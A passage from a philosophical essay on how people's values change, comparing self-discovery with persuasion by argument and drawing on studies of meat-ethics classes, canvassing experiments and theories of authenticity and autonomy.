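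Critics object that someone who starts with prejudices may end up with more consistent prejudices. A slave owner, for example, could make his principles fit his judgements. Norman Daniels and others answer that people should also test their views against rival moral theories and what is known about psychology and society. This would expose the errors of a slave owner who relied on false beliefs about the people he enslaved, but it might not move one who had the facts right and didn't care.

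### Accepting a conclusion without caring

Someone can lose an argument, as Nadia did, without coming to care about its conclusion. R. M. Hare would have doubted that someone who stayed indifferent had really accepted the conclusion. In *The Language of Morals* (1952), he held that anyone who sincerely agrees that she ought to do something will do it when the time comes, if she can. David Brink, in *Moral Realism and the Foundations of Ethics* (1989), argues that an amoralist is possible, someone who agrees that something is wrong and asks why she should care. Depression gives some support to Brink's view. Michael Stocker pointed out in *Desiring the Bad* (1979) that people in despair can lose all desire to pursue what they still believe is good, much as Barak did with his partnership.

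If people can accept a conclusion without caring about it, giving them another premise may not make them care. Nadia came to care by sitting in on hearings for several months. People's minds may often change this way. *Commentary on Jens Kjeldsen's "What makes us change our minds in everyday life?"* (Weger, 2020) discusses interviews with people who had changed their opinions on important questions. Weger noticed that none of them credited a particular message or campaign. They described working through doubts over a long period, and he suggests that people may persuade themselves more than others persuade them. But the interviewees were relying on memory and may have forgotten an argument that started the change.

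### Teaching the ethics of eating meat

Peter Singer believes that his arguments against eating meat change what people eat. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel had reason to doubt this, because he and Joshua Rust had found that philosophy professors are much more likely than other professors to call eating meat morally bad, yet report eating it at about the same rate. Schwitzgebel and Singer tested the question with Bradford Cokelet in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (2020), an experiment with 1,332 students in four courses at the University of California, Riverside. Some discussion groups covered the ethics of eating meat and the others covered charity. The meat groups read a ten-page article by James Rachels, who argues that factory farming causes animals enormous suffering and that enjoying the taste of meat doesn't justify it. They discussed it for 50 minutes and could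 also watch an 11-minute film with footage from factory farms.

About a week later, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group. The researchers also obtained 13,642 campus food receipts for 495 of the students and focused on purchases of at least $4.99, which are more likely to be meals. The share of these purchases containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the charity group. Hardly anyone became a vegetarian, but students in the meat group generally bought somewhat less meat for at least several weeks. In a smaller test with $10 restaurant vouchers, 90% of each group bought meat or fish.

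The charity groups had read an article in which Singer argues that people should give money to save lives instead of spending it on luxuries. Yet they were less inclined than the meat groups to agree that they would avoid spending large sums on luxuries. They may have resented the challenge or realised how much they would have to give up.

All the teaching assistants in the meat groups were vegetarians, so the students might have been copying someone they liked. The film might also have affected them more than the argument did. In *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023) repeated the lesson with 730 students, used mostly non-vegetarian assistants and showed the film to only half the students. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% to 54%, and the film made no detectable difference. Every student had the lesson,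 so part of the rise could have come from something else that happened that term. To see whether purchases changed, the researchers compared 113 of these students with 226 who weren't taking the courses. The table gives the share of purchases of $4.99 or more that contained meat in the two experiments.

| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, meat lesson | 52% | 45% |
| First experiment, charity lesson | 52% | 52% |
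| Second experiment, meat lesson with film | 51% | 37% |
| Second experiment, meat lesson without film | 50% | 47% |
| Second experiment, no lesson | 52% | 53% |

Purchases fell by about as much among students whose assistants ate meat, which makes copying a less likely explanation. The students who didn't see the film come closest to a test of argument alone, because the researchers asked their assistants to keep the discussion unemotional. The fall in this group, from 50% to 47%, could easily be chance. When the researchers counted purchases of every size, the share fell from 30% to 25%, which was only just statistically significant. Reading and discussion seem to be enough to change what students say about meat, but the evidence that they change what students eat is weaker.

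These figures may also reflect the gap between accepting and caring. In the first experiment, the correlation between students' opinion of factory-farmed meat and how often they bought meat afterwards was only −0.13, so opinion accounted for less than 2% of the variation. The true link is probably stronger, because many students had only a few receipts. Still, Schwitzgebel and colleagues think some students may have bought less meat without changing their beliefs, perhaps because ham had become less appealing.

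It also isn't clear that the students' values changed. Rachels's article contains facts about farming as well as an argument. A student who had always hated cruelty could choose a different lunch after learning how farmers keep pigs, without any change in her values. The questionnaires included no question about how much students cared about animals.

The same doubt applies to lessons about the climate. Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe an experiment by Jalil, Tasoff and Bustamante, who taught economics students about the effects of meat on the climate and on health. Meat fell from about 58% to 54% of these students' purchases, then returned to roughly its old level by the end of the year. But in a larger dataset covering three years, students who had a climate lesson ate 5.6 percentage points less meat, with no sign of a reversal. In *Educational Presentations Reduce Meat Consumption*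 (2025), a study of 102 British students, about 20% of those who watched a video on the environment or on animal ethics chose a plant-based meal for a free dinner, compared with none of the control group.

A recent meta-analysis of the most rigorous trials concluded that there is still no well-validated way to get people to eat less meat and animal products overall. Jan (2025) criticises the meta-analysis for leaving out small studies and guessing at many effect sizes, so the question remains open (*Evaluation 2 of "Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products"*).

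### Arguments and stories on the doorstep

The political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman have compared arguments with personal stories more directly. Their paper *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (2019) reports an experiment on attitudes to unauthorised immigrants in Tennessee and California. They randomly assigned 7,870 registered voters to three kinds of conversation, and canvassers reached 2,374 of them at home.

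In the short version, the canvasser asked for the voter's opinion, corrected common misconceptions and argued for more welcoming policies. In the full version, they also exchanged stories. The canvasser talked about an immigrant he knew, or about himself if he was an immigrant, and asked about a time when someone had shown the voter compassion. He listened without criticising anything the voter said. A control group had a brief chat about something else.

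The short version had no detectable effect. The full version made voters' attitudes more favourable by 0.08 standard deviations on average, and the effect lasted at least four months. That is enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. On average, voters strongly supported 33% of the welcoming policies after the full version, compared with 29% in the control group.

The full conversations averaged 11 minutes and the short ones 5, so the extra time might have mattered, though longer conversations didn't work better in another of the researchers' experiments. The result also doesn't show that arguments are useless. The Riverside students had an article to read and most of an hour to raise objections, while these voters had five minutes with a stranger who arrived unannounced.

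Kalla and Broockman expected stories to help because people dislike admitting they were wrong and argue back less against a story than against an argument. If stories work because people examine them less critically, they have something in common with manipulation. But the canvassers also asked voters what they made of the stories and encouraged them to draw their own conclusions aloud, and voters could have drawn different ones.

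In two further experiments, on attitudes to transgender people, the researchers found effects of 0.08 in person and 0.04 by phone. In one of these experiments, voters who only watched other people's stories on video changed as much as those who also exchanged stories with the canvasser. In *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?*, Kalla and Broockman (2023) separately tested strategies that earlier conversations had combined, such as recalling a similar experience of one's own and hearing about someone else's. Their evidence favoured hearing about someone else's. The voters may therefore have changed more by learning what another person's life was like than by remembering that they valued compassion. Such learning is close to what Hume thought reasoning could do for moral feeling.

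## Is there a real difference between the two kinds of change?

Rokeach's students changed partly because an experimenter gave them an argument, and Nadia's colleague could argue with her only because she had once helped a stranger. Cases like these suggest that discovery and persuasion may be the same thing.

### Two ways to deny the difference

One could deny the difference by arguing that all persuasion is sharpening. Singer's pond example and Williams's view of reasons both suggest that an argument about values has to start from something the listener already accepts or cares about. If the conclusion follows from that, she was already committed to it, and the argument has only shown her what her own values required.

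The other way is to say that all discovery is argument. Omar had to work out what explained his regret and his detours around the orchard, and then decide whether old trees were worth caring about. At both steps he relied on reasons he could have examined and rejected, so he seems to have persuaded himself.

The first argument proves too much. A student may accept the axioms of geometry but not believe that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles until she sees the proof, even though the theorem follows from the axioms. In the same way, a value can follow from a person's existing values without being one of them yet.

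One way to check is Richardson's condition that every act carrying out the new norm must also carry out the old one. If Nadia's old norm was to help people she knows, defending a stranger doesn't carry it out, so she hasn't merely sharpened it. But her old norm may have been to help anyone in need, though she had only ever applied it to friends, in which case the colleague has told her to apply it consistently. The week she spent on her friend's brother may not be enough to show which norm she held.

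As for the second argument, Omar did reason, but about two different things. His conclusion that he cared about the trees could be true even if old trees were worthless, and it would be false if he had avoided the road because of a dangerous bend. His conclusion that old trees are worth caring about doesn't depend on why he avoided the road.

### The dilemma of self-creation

A more serious threat comes from an argument about whether people can give themselves new values at all. Galen Strawson argued in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility* (1994) that nobody is ultimately responsible for their character, because they would have had to create it themselves. In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, Agnes Callard (2018) turns his argument into a dilemma about values. If a value follows from those a person already has, it isn't really new. If it doesn't, the person acquired it by accident or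 through outside influence, not through their own work.

Suppose Paulo wants to be close to his teenage daughter and realises that he will have to take an interest in football. If he had no feelings about football before, he has only found a means to something he already wanted. If he has always despised it, his discovery doesn't explain why he takes it up, since he could have given up on being close to his daughter instead. If he takes it up because she matters more to him, he is still only working out what his old values imply. If nothing he values favours either choice, he has chosen on a whim, which isn't much of an achievement.

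If the dilemma is sound, nobody can acquire a new value through an argument and also deserve credit for it. Either the colleague refined a value Nadia already had, or he caused her to change, as Owen Wingrave's father might cause Owen to change with a stirring speech.

One could reply that Paulo may need years to work out what his love for his daughter involves, and may be a very different man by the end. Callard accepts this, but asks how he came to love her, and the same dilemma applies to that earlier change. Choosing between values doesn't create them either. Sartre described a young man in wartime France who had to choose between staying with his mother and going to fight, but he already cared about both. If we keep looking further back for the point at which someone created their values, we eventually reach a small child who isn't yet able to create any.

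### Aspiration

Callard thinks the dilemma depends on an assumption about which self sets the standard. The earlier and later selves must be connected by reasons, or the change is an accident, but the later self must also have a value that doesn't derive from the earlier self's values. These requirements conflict only if the earlier self's values determine how the later self ought to be. Callard thinks the later self sets the standard in aspiration, which is working towards a value one does not yet fully grasp. The aspirant looks up to the person she hopes to become and judges her present efforts by that person's standards. Her present desires still cause her to act, so the future doesn't have to affect the past.

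Callard's main example is a student who wants to appreciate classical music. The student pinches herself to stay awake at concerts and arranges to meet a friend there so that she won't go to the cinema instead. Pinching yourself is normally a sign that you aren't enjoying the music. The student's pinching makes sense as a response to music only because she hopes one day to listen without doing it.

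Callard calls the student's reasons proleptic, meaning that she acts on them in anticipation of a reason she can't yet fully appreciate. One part of such a reason is something she already wants, such as a good grade. The other part is the value of music, which she will understand properly only if she succeeds. The Nadia who lost the argument may have such a reason for sitting in on hearings. At first she might go because she promised her colleague, but if keeping a promise were all she ever got out of it, she would feel that she had missed the point.

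Callard contrasts aspiration with self-cultivation, in which people develop a trait because of something they already value. Someone who values his health may join a gym in the hope of coming to enjoy exercise, and he knows from the start that the enjoyment will serve his health. She also discusses an investment banker whom the philosopher Jean Hampton had read about in the newspapers. As a teenager he wanted to be a clown, but his parents discouraged him, and he went on to make a lot of money on Wall Street. When he realised that he might die without going to clown school, he quit and went. Hampton admired him for making himself who he wanted to be. Callard is struck by how little he had to learn, because he had known what he wanted since boyhood, so in this report's terms he renewed a commitment.

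She thinks sharpening also differs from aspiration. A man who wants an entertaining evening may not have decided between a party and a quiet dinner, but he knows he should finish his work first. He can act on the part of his aim he understands and leave the rest for later. The music student can't separate the two parts as clearly. She has to act before she understands what she is after, and she depends on her teacher to tell her whether she is making progress.

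If Callard is right, some changes do bring new values, and the person deserves credit for them. But her distinction doesn't quite match the one between discovery and persuasion, because an argument isn't what makes someone an aspirant. An argument might start someone aspiring, but so might an experience, such as eating a few good meals in Osaka. Callard also points out that a woman may conclude that her feminism commits her to caring about a form of activism, and still not care about it.

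### Leaps and partial understanding

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul argues that some changes are too drastic to choose in the ordinary way. A woman who has never had a child can't know what having one will be like for her, and it may also change what she wants. So she can't choose by imagining the two lives, estimating how much she would value each and picking the better one. Paul suggests that she can still choose rationally by asking whether she wants to find out what that life is like and who she would become.

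Thomason (2019) explains in *Review of Agnes Callard's "Aspiration"* that Callard sees the decision to become a parent as one moment in a longer process rather than a leap. People who are thinking about having children spend time with other people's children, read about parenthood and try to imagine it. By the time they decide, they already partly share a parent's values.

Wolfson (2024), in *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, replies that babysitting differs from parenthood because a babysitter can go home. Many parents say that the first sight of their newborn changed them, and he finds it hard to see this as a rational process. But a music student can drop the class and remain much the same person. Callard's account therefore fits the student better than the parents. If these parents are right about what happened to them, they came to value something new without discovering it in themselves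 or hearing an argument for it.

Wolfson also doubts that anyone needs proleptic reasons. He describes the music student in two ways. In the first, she once heard a piece that moved her, or noticed that her friends got more out of music than she did, and she is curious. Wanting to find out what they hear in it is a good reason, and she already has it. In the second, music leaves her cold and she feels guilty about not appreciating something so admired. She has a reason here too, though it concerns herself more than music. He thinks Callard credits her student with a partial grasp of music's value but then describes her as if she had none, so Callard needs a special kind of reason to fill the gap.

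Wolfson seems right that the student can explain what she is doing. People often try things they don't yet understand, as in his example of ordering liver and onions for the first time. Callard could still say that the student's present reasons don't settle whether she has succeeded. The student may hope to hear what her friends hear and find it nothing like what she expected. But if Wolfson is right about her motives, her new value grew out of an interest she already had. The main difference between her and someone who sharpens a value is then how little she understood at the start.

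### Models in which different properties count

Decision theorists describe the same changes without any mention of earlier and later selves. Dietrich and List, who base preferences on the properties a person attends to, give an exact rule for this. Let *M* be the set of properties that count for a person at a given time. She likes option *x* at least as much as option *y* if and only if

{properties in *M* that *x* has} ranks at least as high as {properties in *M* that *y* has}.

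The set *M* can change, but the ranking of combinations stays the same.

Suppose only two properties of Nadia's jobs could ever count for her. The firm pays well, and at the legal aid office she would defend tenants. Suppose also that she ranks having both properties first, then defending tenants alone, then good pay alone, then neither. Her preference depends on what counts:

| What counts for Nadia | What the firm offers | What legal aid offers | Which she prefers |
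|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Good pay | Nothing | The firm |
| Tenants | Nothing | Defending tenants | Legal aid |
| Both | Good pay | Defending tenants | Legal aid |
| Neither | Nothing | Nothing | Neither |

If only pay counts at first and then tenants begin to count too, she moves from the first row to the third and resigns. She makes the same move whether she has been looking through her old files or listening to her colleague.

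The fixed ranking makes it even harder to tell these stories apart, because it placed tenants above pay before tenants counted for her. Dietrich and List allow two interpretations of the ranking. If it consists of judgements about what is better, then Nadia already judged that defending tenants was better than a large salary, which is false in the story where she had never felt that strangers were her concern. If it consists of dispositions, it means only that she would prefer legal aid if tenants came to count for her, which would be true of anyone the colleague could have persuaded.

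Boissonnet, Ghersengorin and Gleyze (2022), in *Revealed Deliberate Preference Change*, develop the model by letting people decide which properties, or attributes, count. An employer who realises that she has been hiring by gender can decide that gender will no longer matter. She decides by a "meta-preference", a ranking of the possible sets of attributes, but she can only reconsider attributes she has become aware of. The paper mentions education, social interactions, the media and introspection as ways of becoming aware. The model treats them all alike, so it doesn't distinguish Omar's self-examination from an argument made by someone else.

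On renewal, Boissonnet and colleagues assume that someone who deliberates well won't change her mind twice about an attribute unless the second change also involves another attribute that she left alone the first time. For one version of Nadia, tenants counted at twenty-five, stopped counting by thirty and counted again at forty. If nothing else had changed, they would conclude that she hadn't deliberated consistently, or that they had overlooked an attribute. The first conclusion seems fair, since she never decided against legal aid and only stopped mentioning it. If she had decided to put pay first, one would look for something new at forty, such as caring about how she will look back on her life.

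Boissonnet and colleagues also show that two people can start out identical, become aware of the same things in a different order and end up opposed. In their example, two voters choose between an honest candidate and a corrupt one with stronger convictions. Each voter lets an attribute count if this makes her favourite candidate look better to her. Suppose the corrupt candidate's convictions are worth 9 points and the honest one's are worth 4, while honesty adds 3 points and corruption subtracts 4. (The figures are invented, but they satisfy the model's conditions.)

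- The first voter hears a debate and prefers the corrupt candidate, by 9 to 4. Then she learns about the corruption. If she let it count, the honest candidate would win by 7 to 5, but her favourite would then be worth only 7 points instead of 9. So she ignores it.
- The second voter learns about the corruption first, lets it count and prefers the honest candidate. When she later hears the debate, she still prefers him, by 7 to 5.

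The first voter is not a good example of sound reasoning. Still, this result makes it harder to say that a person's new values were contained in her old ones, since the same starting point led to opposite outcomes.

Boissonnet and colleagues hold the ranking itself fixed, for much the same reason that Stigler and Becker held tastes fixed. But suppose Nadia has always considered both pay and tenants, and now gives tenants more weight. This is a natural way to describe a change in values, but the model rules it out unless someone can find a third attribute to explain it.

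In *Dietrich and List on reasons*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz says he thinks Dietrich and List haven't really explained what makes a property count. Suppose you choose coffee over peppermint tea because of the taste, and the coffee comes in a red cup and the tea in a blue one. A model in which only the colour of the cup counts would predict the same choice. If a property counts because it is the person's reason, then one has to know her reasons before using the model. Her other choices can help show what they are. If Nadia left the firm because of the tenants and not because the new office is closer to her flat, she will probably also vote for a council that funds legal aid. But these choices would only show what counts for her now, not how it came to count.

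### Marks of difference

If a person's choices don't distinguish discovery from persuasion, their reasons might. One could ask Nadia why she defends strangers, and keep asking until she has no further reason to give. The Nadia who renewed her commitment might say this is why she went to law school, whereas the one who lost the argument might say a stranger's need matters as much as anyone's. But if someone asks the first Nadia why defending strangers was worth going to law school for, she will probably start talking about tenants too. Her answer about law school explains how she changed but doesn't justify the value. So her reasons distinguish the two kinds of change only if one asks about the change rather than the value.

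The two changes differ more clearly in what would cast doubt on them. If the Nadia who went through her files learns that she remembers the unpaid clients' names because her secretary had put their photographs in the files, she should be less sure that she had cared about them all along. This gives her no reason to think that tenants don't matter. If the persuaded Nadia finds a good reason why people owe less to strangers than to friends, she should reconsider whether strangers' needs matter as much as she had concluded, but she has learned nothing new about her past.

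This works best soon after the change. A year later, the persuaded Nadia may know dozens of tenants by name. She might then find a hole in her colleague's argument and still go to court the next morning, because the value she adopted through that argument no longer depends on it.

People's own descriptions are a weaker guide. Someone who renews a commitment may say "I had lost sight of this", and someone who loses an argument may say "I was wrong". But the Nadia who discovered her value in her files could also say "I was wrong", because she had thought of herself as a deals lawyer. She was wrong about herself, while the persuaded Nadia was wrong about strangers. Callard observes that a successful aspirant may look back and say that this was what she was after all along, even though she couldn't have said at the time what it was. Her saying so doesn't prove that she had the value from the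 beginning.

### Kind or degree?

The two changes have different kinds of grounds, as Omar's two conclusions did. A good argument for preserving old trees can't show that he ever cared about them, and he can't justify caring about them with evidence about his past.

By contrast, how new a value is is a matter of degree. Callard borrows the philosopher Otto Neurath's image of sailors who have to rebuild their boat at sea. They can replace only a few planks at a time, because they have to stand on the others, but they could eventually turn a rowboat into a warship. In the same way, a person might sharpen a value many times, each time building on what she already cared about, and end up with one that her younger self wouldn't have recognised. There need not be any particular step at which it became a new value.

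Most changes also involve both discovery and argument. Nadia's colleague relied on one premise about her own motive, which only she could confirm, and another about strangers in general. He needed the first premise to begin his argument, but it alone would have shown her only that she was kinder than she had thought. Her change was partly discovery, but he had to persuade her of the part about strangers in general, which took her beyond anything she had cared about before.

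Other cases mix the two kinds of change differently. Suppose a woman gives up meat at nineteen because she loves animals, gradually goes back to eating it in her twenties, and gives it up again at forty after reading Rachels on factory farming. She has renewed an old commitment because of an argument she had never heard. Hampton's banker may have renewed his wish to be a clown and then found that he had a lot to learn about clowning, including what is good about it.

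Aspiration can be hard to identify even while it is happening. Thomason imagines someone who wants to like yoga and can't tell whether she is starting to feel relaxed or only telling herself so. Thomason doubts that hindsight always helps, because people can change without trying to. Someone might start getting up early because that is the only time she can exercise. Then she begins to wake early on other days, notices that she is in a better mood and gets more done, and is surprised when a friend calls her a morning person. She came to value early mornings through habit, without setting out to or being argued into it, and discovered this only afterwards.

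## What makes a changed value a person's own?

When a woman's values change and she joins a convent, her friends may say that she isn't herself any more, or that she has finally become herself. Which they say probably depends on what they think of convents. Philosophers have looked for a better test of whether a value is a person's own. Different philosophers have held that it is hers if it was in her all along, she chose it, she approves of it, she acquired it in the right way, or other people have treated her in a way that lets her think for herself.

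### A self that was already there

Jean-Jacques Rousseau held in the eighteenth century that people should take their direction from within. Varga and Guignon explain in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authenticity* (2014) that this requires separating the core of one's inner life from its periphery, since nobody can follow every impulse. On this view, people are authentic when they act from the core. Rousseau thought that competitive societies make people play roles until they lose touch with their core.

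This account fits discovery well. The Nadia who went through her files found that only the unpaid cases had ever engaged her, so her merger work looks like a role and her concern for the tenants looks like part of her core. The account is harder to apply to the Nadia who was persuaded, because she had never felt that strangers were her concern. Charles Taylor allows that a person can authentically follow a moral source outside herself if it resonates within her. But the colleague's argument didn't resonate with Nadia at first. She just couldn't answer it, and a strict follower of Rousseau might say she took on somebody else's value.

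The account has more trouble with people whose oldest feelings are bad. Suppose Karl learned to despise foreigners before he could read. When he is thirty, a workmate argues him out of it, and he spends years living up to what he now believes, though the old contempt still comes first when he is tired. If the core is whatever lies deepest, Karl's decency is not his own. Rousseau would answer that people are sympathetic by nature and that Karl got his contempt from society, but Nietzsche and Freud gave reasons to doubt that people are naturally sympathetic. People may also identify Karl's core by which part of him they like. In *Value Judgments and the True Self* (2014), George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe found that people's own moral values influenced what they took someone else's true self to be.

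### Choosing oneself

Existentialist philosophers denied that there is a finished self to be true to. Martin Heidegger's word for authenticity in *Being and Time* (1927) is built on the German word for "own". On his view, a new teacher, like everyone else, has to start with the ways of doing things she finds around her, and she makes the role her own by committing herself to what she does in it throughout her life. Jean-Paul Sartre went further in *Being and Nothingness* (1943). He accepted that people can't choose their past or their body, but thought they always choose what these facts mean. He used "bad faith" for a kind of self-deception, such as when someone acts as though she were a thing with a fixed nature.

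The persuaded Nadia can be authentic in Sartre's sense, as long as she doesn't claim that the argument left her no choice. Authenticity is harder for the Nadia with the files. Her memories of her clients are facts about her past, and if she says "it turns out this is just who I am", she is treating a decision as a discovery. Moran made a milder version of this point when he said that evidence about oneself doesn't settle what is worth caring about.

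But people never chose some of the values that seem most their own. A mother may be unable to stop caring about her son, however badly he treats her. Sartre would have to say that she chooses every day to regard her love as fixed, which is hard to believe if she has tried to stop caring.

### Endorsement and wholeheartedness

On Harry Frankfurt's account, the mother's love can be her own even if she didn't choose it, but she must approve of it. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), he describes an addict who craves a drug and wishes the craving didn't move him to act. When this addict takes the drug, he acts against his own will. Another addict is happy with his craving, and Frankfurt regards that craving as his own.

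But an addict's wish to be free of a craving is itself a desire, so we can ask what makes that wish his own. Frankfurt came to say that we can stop asking this when a person is satisfied with what moves him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* describes this satisfaction as an absence of "restlessness or resistance". Such a person is wholehearted, meaning he isn't divided about what he wants to be moved by.

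Frankfurt's test is the same for values reached by discovery and by persuasion. Nadia would have failed it on the evening she lost the argument, because she felt nothing for the strangers whose claims she had conceded. Some months later, she could pass it as well as the Nadia who had cared all along.

A victim of manipulation could pass this test too. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) discusses Alfred Mele's example of Sally, one of the kindest people on earth. While she sleeps, a team of psychologists erases her values and implants those of Chuck, a man who enjoys killing and who, when he was younger, set out to become wholehearted about his cruelty. Sally wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour. The desire surprises her, because she still has her memories, but on reflection she finds that it fits everything she now values, and she kills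 him.

Frankfurt accepted this consequence. He wrote in 2002 that a person is responsible for what she does with a new character even if a manipulator gave it to her, because circumstances beyond our control shape all of us. His position is consistent, but it means that Sally can't tell from her wholehearted approval whether anyone has tampered with her.

### How the person came by the value

John Christman and Mele both think a value's history matters to whether it is a person's own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Personal Autonomy* (2002) groups them because both are interested in whether a person can evaluate her motives by her own reasoning.

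Christman originally proposed that a person's desire is authentic if she didn't resist its development when she attended to it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had attended to it. In a later version, he asks whether she would feel alienated from the desire if she reflected on how it developed, either by judging it badly or by recoiling from it. By this later test, the Nadia whose partners trained her with praise has an authentic love of the work if she would laugh and go back to her clients when she found out, but not if she would feel used.

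Paul Benson objects that people can absorb a value too deeply to recoil from it. His example, which Natalie Stoljar discusses in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, is an eighteen-year-old student who does well and has many friends, but regularly feels bad about herself because she doesn't have the right look. She spends a lot of time and money on her hair and her body. Benson thinks she wouldn't have resisted learning these standards of appearance even if she had watched herself learn them, because she would already have been using them to judge.

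Mele looks at what the process did to the person's abilities, not at how she would react to learning about it. The psychologists bypassed Sally's capacity to assess her values critically and decide which to keep. This explanation doesn't depend on anyone having meant to change her, so it also covers Natalie, who undergoes the same change because of a freak electromagnetic storm. But bypassing can't be all that matters. De Marco and Cyr describe Carl, who has sworn off snacks for six months. A manipulator flashes subliminal messages that give him a medium-strength urge to eat one about once a day, and he gives in about 5% of the time. When he gives in, he could have resisted, just as he could an ordinary urge, so it seems odd to excuse him.

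On Mele's account, persuasion is easier to defend than discovery, though Rousseau would lead one to expect the reverse. An honest argument works by engaging the person's judgement. People who discover that they hold a value don't thereby learn how they acquired it, and many values are acquired in childhood. One could reply that a small child has no developed capacities to bypass. But the same could be said of Susan Wolf's example of JoJo, whose father, a sadistic tyrant, raises him to admire and share his cruelty. Wolf doubts that anyone with such a childhood could have turned out differently.

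Another of Mele's cases also casts doubt on whether values changed by argument are a person's own. A goddess creates a zygote in such a way that the man it becomes, Ernie, will do a particular thing thirty years later. She never interferes again, so nothing bypasses his judgement. Suppose she arranged for him to meet a certain argument at thirty and accept it. De Marco and Cyr report that many people think Ernie isn't fully responsible for what he does, but attributing this to the manipulator would leave Natalie's case unexplained. They are writing about responsibility, and a person can be responsible for an act that expresses a value she disowns. Still, Ernie's case makes it harder to say that a value is his simply because he reasoned his way to it.

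Buss and Westlund raise a more general problem in their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. Anyone who adds a historical condition has to distinguish reasoning that makes a person autonomous from reasoning that undermines her autonomy, which is hard to do without already assuming an account of autonomy.

### What other people contribute

Feminist philosophers who defend relational accounts of autonomy point out that people learn to govern themselves from parents, teachers and friends, so other people do not only threaten autonomy, as they mostly have in the cases so far. People depend on others even to discover what they value. Carolyn McLeod describes Anna, who has a miscarriage at six weeks. People tell women in her position that the miscarriage was a blessing in disguise, and Anna loses confidence in her ability to say what she feels. Omar too might have stopped treating his regret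 as evidence of anything if his brother had kept telling him that they were only trees.

Some relational theorists think autonomy consists partly in how a person deals with others. Andrea Westlund holds that autonomous people are disposed to answer for their commitments when challenged. She imagines two fundamentalist women who both accept a subordinate position. One is prepared to engage with her critics' objections, even if they don't convince her, and Westlund considers only her autonomous. On this view, the colleague's challenge gave Nadia a chance to exercise her autonomy.

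Benson describes an excitable, imaginative woman whose husband, a doctor she trusts, regards her outbursts as signs of mental illness. She comes to agree with him because his reasons are the kind that respected scientists accept. She can still reason as well as before, but she no longer thinks herself competent to answer for what she does, and Benson concludes that she has lost her autonomy. Her husband may have believed everything he told her. So even sincere persuasion can undermine a person's autonomy if it takes away her trust in her own judgement.

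Oppression can distort discovery as well. Jon Elster illustrates what philosophers call an adaptive preference with the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides that he doesn't want them. On Elster's account, such a preference forms unconsciously, to spare the person the discomfort of wanting what she can't have. Others also apply the term to preferences formed through lifelong habit. Martha Nussbaum writes about Vasanti, a poor working woman in India who thought that her husband's violence was painful and bad, but part of a woman's lot. Someone in a similar position might examine her feelings carefully and find that all she wants is a quiet house. She could be right about what she wants, even if she wouldn't have wanted it had there been somewhere else to go.

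Some theorists conclude that nobody can autonomously value her own subservience, whatever she thinks about it. Thomas Hill's Deferential Wife buys the clothes her husband prefers, moves to whichever city suits his career and counts her own interests as less important than his. Frankfurt's account treats these values as her own because she holds them wholeheartedly, but these theorists would say she does not hold them autonomously. However, their view would also imply this about women who have thought hard about their position. Uma Narayan describes women of the Sufi Pirzadi community in India who live largely secluded in their homes. They say that seclusion limits their education and makes them dependent on men, but also that it brings them modesty and standing, which they value.

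Serene Khader objects to building social conditions into the definition of autonomy in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy* (2020). She argues that this leads to perverse conclusions when people use autonomy to set limits on paternalism. If oppressed people lack autonomy by definition, others seem to have less reason to respect their decisions, even though others already overrule them too often.

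### Being able to steer the change

Nora Ammann, an AI safety researcher, has proposed that a change in a person's values is legitimate to the extent that the person directs it and can slow, stop or redirect it. She borrows the word "legitimate" from political philosophy, where it concerns the procedures by which a government rules. She considers only how a change came about, because a person whose values have changed would also judge the result by different standards.

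She illustrates this with three people who all end up loving jazz. Daniel fell asleep at a concert with a friend who loves jazz, but he suspects he is missing something, so he spends several weeks listening attentively and going to more concerts. He is what Callard would call an aspirant, and he could give up at any point. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and coercive psychological techniques to make its members love it. She may have gone to the first meetings freely, but after that the cult exploits her weaknesses. Finley has no feelings about jazz until a recommender system, the software that picks which videos a website shows each user, starts offering a lot of jazz videos. A few weeks later, Finley is obsessed with jazz.

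Ammann regards Daniel's change as largely legitimate and Elsa's as largely illegitimate. Both love jazz, so jazz itself can't explain the difference. Finley falls in between. Nobody coerced Finley, but Finley didn't set out to appreciate anything either. The company designed the system mainly to make money, and such systems can encourage compulsive watching, which makes it harder to stop and think.

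A commenter on Ammann's proposal suggested that some changes are acceptable even though nobody can interrupt them. He compared them to crossing a hanging bridge where stopping halfway would be dangerous. A person might approve of such a change both now and later, when they knew much more. Ammann admitted that the example has some force, and that people can be better off for binding themselves. But she doubted that each person has a single better-informed version to consult, or that anyone could know what it would approve. She accepted that her criterion has a drawback, since it would forbid pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful unless each person had a way to back out.

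The person on the bridge at least decided to cross it. New parents who say that the first sight of their baby changed them didn't choose that change and couldn't have stopped it. Similarly, once Nadia sees that she has no answer to her colleague's argument, she can't decide not to see it. But she can still ask someone who disagrees with him, keep looking for an objection, or stay away from the hearings where she might come to care. If that is enough, honest persuasion meets Ammann's criterion fairly well. Ammann doesn't claim that her account is complete, and she wants to test it next on parenting and education, where one person often steers another.

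### How both routes can be authentic

Despite their disagreements, these accounts suggest conditions that would together be enough for a value to be a person's own in most cases:

1. She approves of the value on reflection, unlike the unwilling addict.
2. Nothing bypassed her judgement in the way the psychologists bypassed Sally's, and she would still approve of the value if she learned how she came by it.
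3. She can take objections to it seriously, and trusts herself enough to do so, unlike the doctor's wife.

The Nadia who went through her files can meet all three conditions. She is glad to find that she cares about tenants. If she later traced this to a grandmother who took in evicted neighbours, that wouldn't put her off, and she could still listen to someone who thought she did more good at the firm. The persuaded Nadia can also meet the conditions once she has come to care. She is better placed than most people to meet the second, because she remembers the conversation that led her to care.

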